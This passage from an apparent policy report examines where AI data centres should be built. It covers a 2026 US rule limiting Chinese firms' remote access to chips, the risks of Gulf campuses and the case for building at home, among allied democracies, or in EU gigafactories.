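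Two things limit the host's power. First, chips age quickly, and in the model owners replace them every four years. A seized data centre would soon become outdated, whereas a captured oilfield can produce for decades, and the new owner would find it hard to buy more advanced chips. Second, AI models need frequent updates from their developers. A government that seized a site would get a few years' use of the equipment and probably scare off every other investor. It might still seize one in a war, or if it thought those few years would decide who led in AI.

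### The American rule on rented chips

The country that supplies the chips has power over the host as well. Chinese companies have been getting around American chip controls by renting chips in other countries instead of importing them. The *Financial Times* reported in November 2025 that Alibaba and ByteDance were training their newest models in south-east Asia (cited in 황, 2026, *美 정부, 中 기업의 해외 AI 반도체 우회 사용 차단 추진*). This was generally legal because BIS had decided in 2009 that renting out computing power was not an export (the law firm Wiley, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*).

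A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 closes much of this gap. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains how the rule works.

- Anyone who exports or transfers advanced chips needs a licence if they know that the chips will go into a data centre that provides a lot of compute to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in China, Macau or other countries under an American arms embargo.
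- "A lot" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure of computing power. That is roughly 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips.
- Data centres that share work over a network count as one. A company therefore cannot stay under the limit by spreading a training run over several small sites.
- Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days to get a licence.

The threshold is far below the 10,000 to 100,000 chips that a developer may need to train a leading model, so Chinese companies can still rent compute for small jobs but not for frontier training. Stan (2026) reports in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* that these companies can keep renting chips for the recommendation systems used by online shops and social media.

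The rule separately requires licences to ship advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a higher risk that chips will be diverted to unauthorised users. Companies with American headquarters are exempt if their suppliers file reports. Trade data provide some evidence for the concern about Malaysia. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China, a gap that Epoch AI considers consistent with smuggling.

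BIS (2026) says the aim of the rule is to stop companies using data centres in third countries to get around existing controls. The rule also changes the value of sites the hosts have already built. In *美, 동남아 데이터센터 정조준…중국 AI 반도체 우회 사용 차단*, 박 (2026) reports that Ong Kian Ming, a former Malaysian deputy trade minister, expects it to reduce demand for AI compute in new and existing data centres across south-east Asia. If a 5 per cent rise in revenue adds 8.5 per cent to a site's value, a 5 per cent fall should reduce the value by about as much, which is more than a year's delay would cost. Malaysia attracted data centres with cheap land and electricity, but these don't help an owner who is no longer allowed to serve its customers.

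Clayton and colleagues' theory predicts that hosts will respond to this pressure by looking for another supplier. They don't have a good alternative yet, because Huawei makes so little compute. That gives the United States leverage for now, but it also gives other countries a reason to want Chinese chips to improve.

### Why a data centre is easier to replace than a fab

| | Leading-edge fab | AI data centre |
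|---|---|---|
| Time to build | Over four years for TSMC's first in Arizona | About two years in the United States |
| Moving work to another site | Two to three years to qualify a chip | Hours to copy a model, if the other site has free chips |
| Useful life of the main equipment | Often well over a decade, as older chips still sell | About four years |

If a country loses access to foreign data centres, it can put up new buildings fairly quickly, so it has less need to build spare data centres years before a crisis. In Abilene, OpenAI had the first phase of its data centre running on 147 MW within thirteen months.

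It is harder to fill data centres with chips than to construct the buildings. If a war closed Taiwan's fabs, every country would keep the compute it had but could add very little. If a country's chips were evenly spread in age, a quarter of them would pass the normal replacement age each year. The United States would start in the strongest position, with 72 per cent of recent supply, but could not stay there for long without new chips. The security of data centres therefore depends on the security of fabs, but a fab in Arizona is useful wherever the data centres are.

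A company with many sites can also protect itself cheaply by moving work between them. If it has ten equal data centres that are each 90 per cent busy, and one fails, the other nine have just enough free capacity to take over its work. With only two equally busy sites, the survivor could take on a ninth of the lost work. Training runs for the largest models benefit least, because few companies have tens of thousands of linked chips free at short notice. But developers save copies of a model as they train it, so if they keep those copies elsewhere, they should lose time and equipment in an attack on the site, but not the whole model.

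### Building at home

For American developers, choosing a site in the US over one in the UAE costs about 3.5 per cent of the site's value. That is a low price for avoiding drone attacks and a foreign government's power to shut the site down. By comparison, Kooi's largest estimates would justify paying far more to protect some industries, and TSMC's own accounts imply that making chips outside Taiwan raises its costs by well over half.

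However, the United States may struggle to find enough sites. Phillips-Robins and colleagues cite an Epoch AI estimate that AI data centres will need more than 100 GW worldwide by 2030, about 8 per cent of today's American generating capacity. In North America, buyers wait more than two years on average for large transformers, which the grid needs to change voltage. Most of these transformers are imported, and many critical parts come from China, so data centres built at home would still depend partly on foreign suppliers. New data centres are also unpopular with voters, and legislators in Virginia, Georgia and Oklahoma have proposed bills to block them.

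Carnegie's researchers advise governments to shorten the queues for grid connections instead of paying subsidies. Many connection requests are speculative, and industry insiders say that developers drop two-thirds of them when they have to pay. Texas connects new power plants in two to three years, compared with five to seven in most of the United States, because it doesn't make them wait for every upgrade to the transmission lines. If data centres agreed to cut their use of the grid 1 per cent of the time, the United States and Europe could accommodate about 110 GW of additional data-centre capacity, according to the International Energy Agency.

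The case against subsidies is that data centres already earn enough without them. Chips cost the same everywhere, so a subsidy has to be very large to change where a company builds, and much of the money would go to projects that would go ahead anyway. India's twenty-year tax holiday could save a 100 MW site over half a billion dollars, but the site would gain about as much from opening a year earlier, and faster permits would cost taxpayers far less.

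This is convincing for ordinary commercial sites, but less so for features that protect the public without earning the owner anything, such as hardened buildings, secure rooms for government work or backup capacity in another region. Pigou's reasoning supports paying for those features directly. Phillips-Robins and colleagues accept that governments might support the production of transformers and turbines if the market has really failed. They also point out that server tariffs tax the data centres that the United States wants to attract.

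### Gulf campuses under American conditions

The largest project outside the United States is the UAE–US campus in Abu Dhabi. In *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025), the U.S. Department of Commerce announced it as a 5 GW site under an agreement between the two governments. G42, an Emirati AI company, is building it and will run it with American partners. The campus includes Stargate UAE, a 1 GW project for OpenAI. The first two buildings, which total 200 MW, are now complete, according to *UAE–US AI Campus* (Nagraj, 2026).

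American involvement reduces some of the risks. The UAE needs American permission for each new generation of chips, so it has good reason not to seize the old ones or help China use them. But American involvement doesn't protect against drone attacks, and may even make them more likely. Iran threatened the OpenAI project in Abu Dhabi and called American-linked technology companies in the region legitimate targets.

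Soliman argues that the Gulf is still worth the risk, because the war has not changed its advantages in capital, energy and geography. Gulf governments can spend the $30–50 billion that a gigawatt of compute costs and wait decades for a return. Energy there is cheap and plentiful. A signal's round trip to users in south Asia takes 25–40 milliseconds from the Gulf, compared with 150–200 from the American east coast.

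These are better reasons to run models in the Gulf than to train them there. A delay of 150 milliseconds doesn't matter in a training run that lasts for months. Gulf investors can also fund data centres elsewhere, and an Emirati fund is already backing one in France costing more than $30 billion. Cheap energy has limited value when electricity costs less than 5 per cent of revenue, although being able to supply gigawatts of it quickly is very valuable.

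Soliman also cites Taiwan as proof that an industry can grow stronger under threat of invasion. Taiwan's chip companies have thrived, but the rest of the world now stands to lose trillions of dollars if Taiwan is invaded. Phillips-Robins and colleagues draw the opposite lesson, that the United States should not send its next critical technology to a dangerous region after spending billions to bring chipmaking back from another.

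Customers have begun to hedge by looking for data centre capacity outside the Gulf. Atalan reports that Indian data centres received inquiries for up to 500 MW within a couple of weeks, but expects the war to delay and spread out Gulf investment rather than end it. Atalan proposes that the Gulf states back up one another's data centres and also hold reserve capacity in countries such as India and the United States. Reserve capacity abroad seems much better, since Iran can strike every country in the Gulf.

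### A coalition of democracies

When American sites run short, Phillips-Robins and colleagues would rather see companies build in other democracies. They propose an informal network of partners to share the construction and the political opposition to it. Canada could contribute hydroelectric power, northern Europe a cool climate and wind, and Australia sunshine. Members would speed up reviews of one another's investments, and the United States could give them preferential access to chips.

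Spreading data centres among allies seems to add little cost. In the model, a one-year delay would put the United States behind Finland, Canada and India, which implies that a site in any of them is worth within about 5.5 per cent of an American one. Building new fabs to protect against a Taiwan crisis costs much more. Finland, Canada and Australia are also far apart, so one regional war is unlikely to stop data centres in all three.

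The proposal has some of the same weaknesses as Pax Silica. It relies on governments to keep non-binding promises, and an ally that hosts a large share of American compute would gain the same leverage that Carnegie's researchers worry about Gulf states having. Building is also slow in some allied countries. A German site takes almost eighteen months longer than an American one, so a company that built there would give up roughly $800 million in value unless Germany sped up.

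Part of Carnegie's argument is political and does not depend on costs or resilience. Carnegie argues that authoritarian governments hide failures and suppress dissent, which would make a serious AI accident more likely if they led the field. Readers who accept this may want democracies to host the compute even where the risk of attack is low. But this is a clearer reason to keep compute away from China than to choose Finland over the UAE, since American companies would train the models in either country.

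### Europe's gigafactories

According to Phillips-Robins and colleagues, the European Union has promised up to five large data centres of its own, each with around 100,000 AI chips. It calls them AI gigafactories.

Progress has been slow. In June 2025, the month OpenAI's site in Abilene took delivery of its first Nvidia chips, the Commission received 76 non-binding expressions of interest. By December Abilene was running an estimated 100,000 chips, as many as a gigafactory would have. The Commission was still preparing its formal call for proposals, and construction had not begun by June 2026. Chips go out of date within about four years, so a site planned to match today's largest will be well behind the leaders by the time it opens.

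A gigafactory that opens too late to help Europe catch up could still be useful. An American government could order cloud companies to stop serving European customers, and a data centre in Europe that Microsoft runs might have to obey. A European-owned site could keep working for hospitals, researchers and the armed forces. It would not guarantee Europe the next generation of chips, because Nvidia would design them and TSMC would make most of them. Europe's best protection against being refused those chips is ASML, whose machines both companies need.
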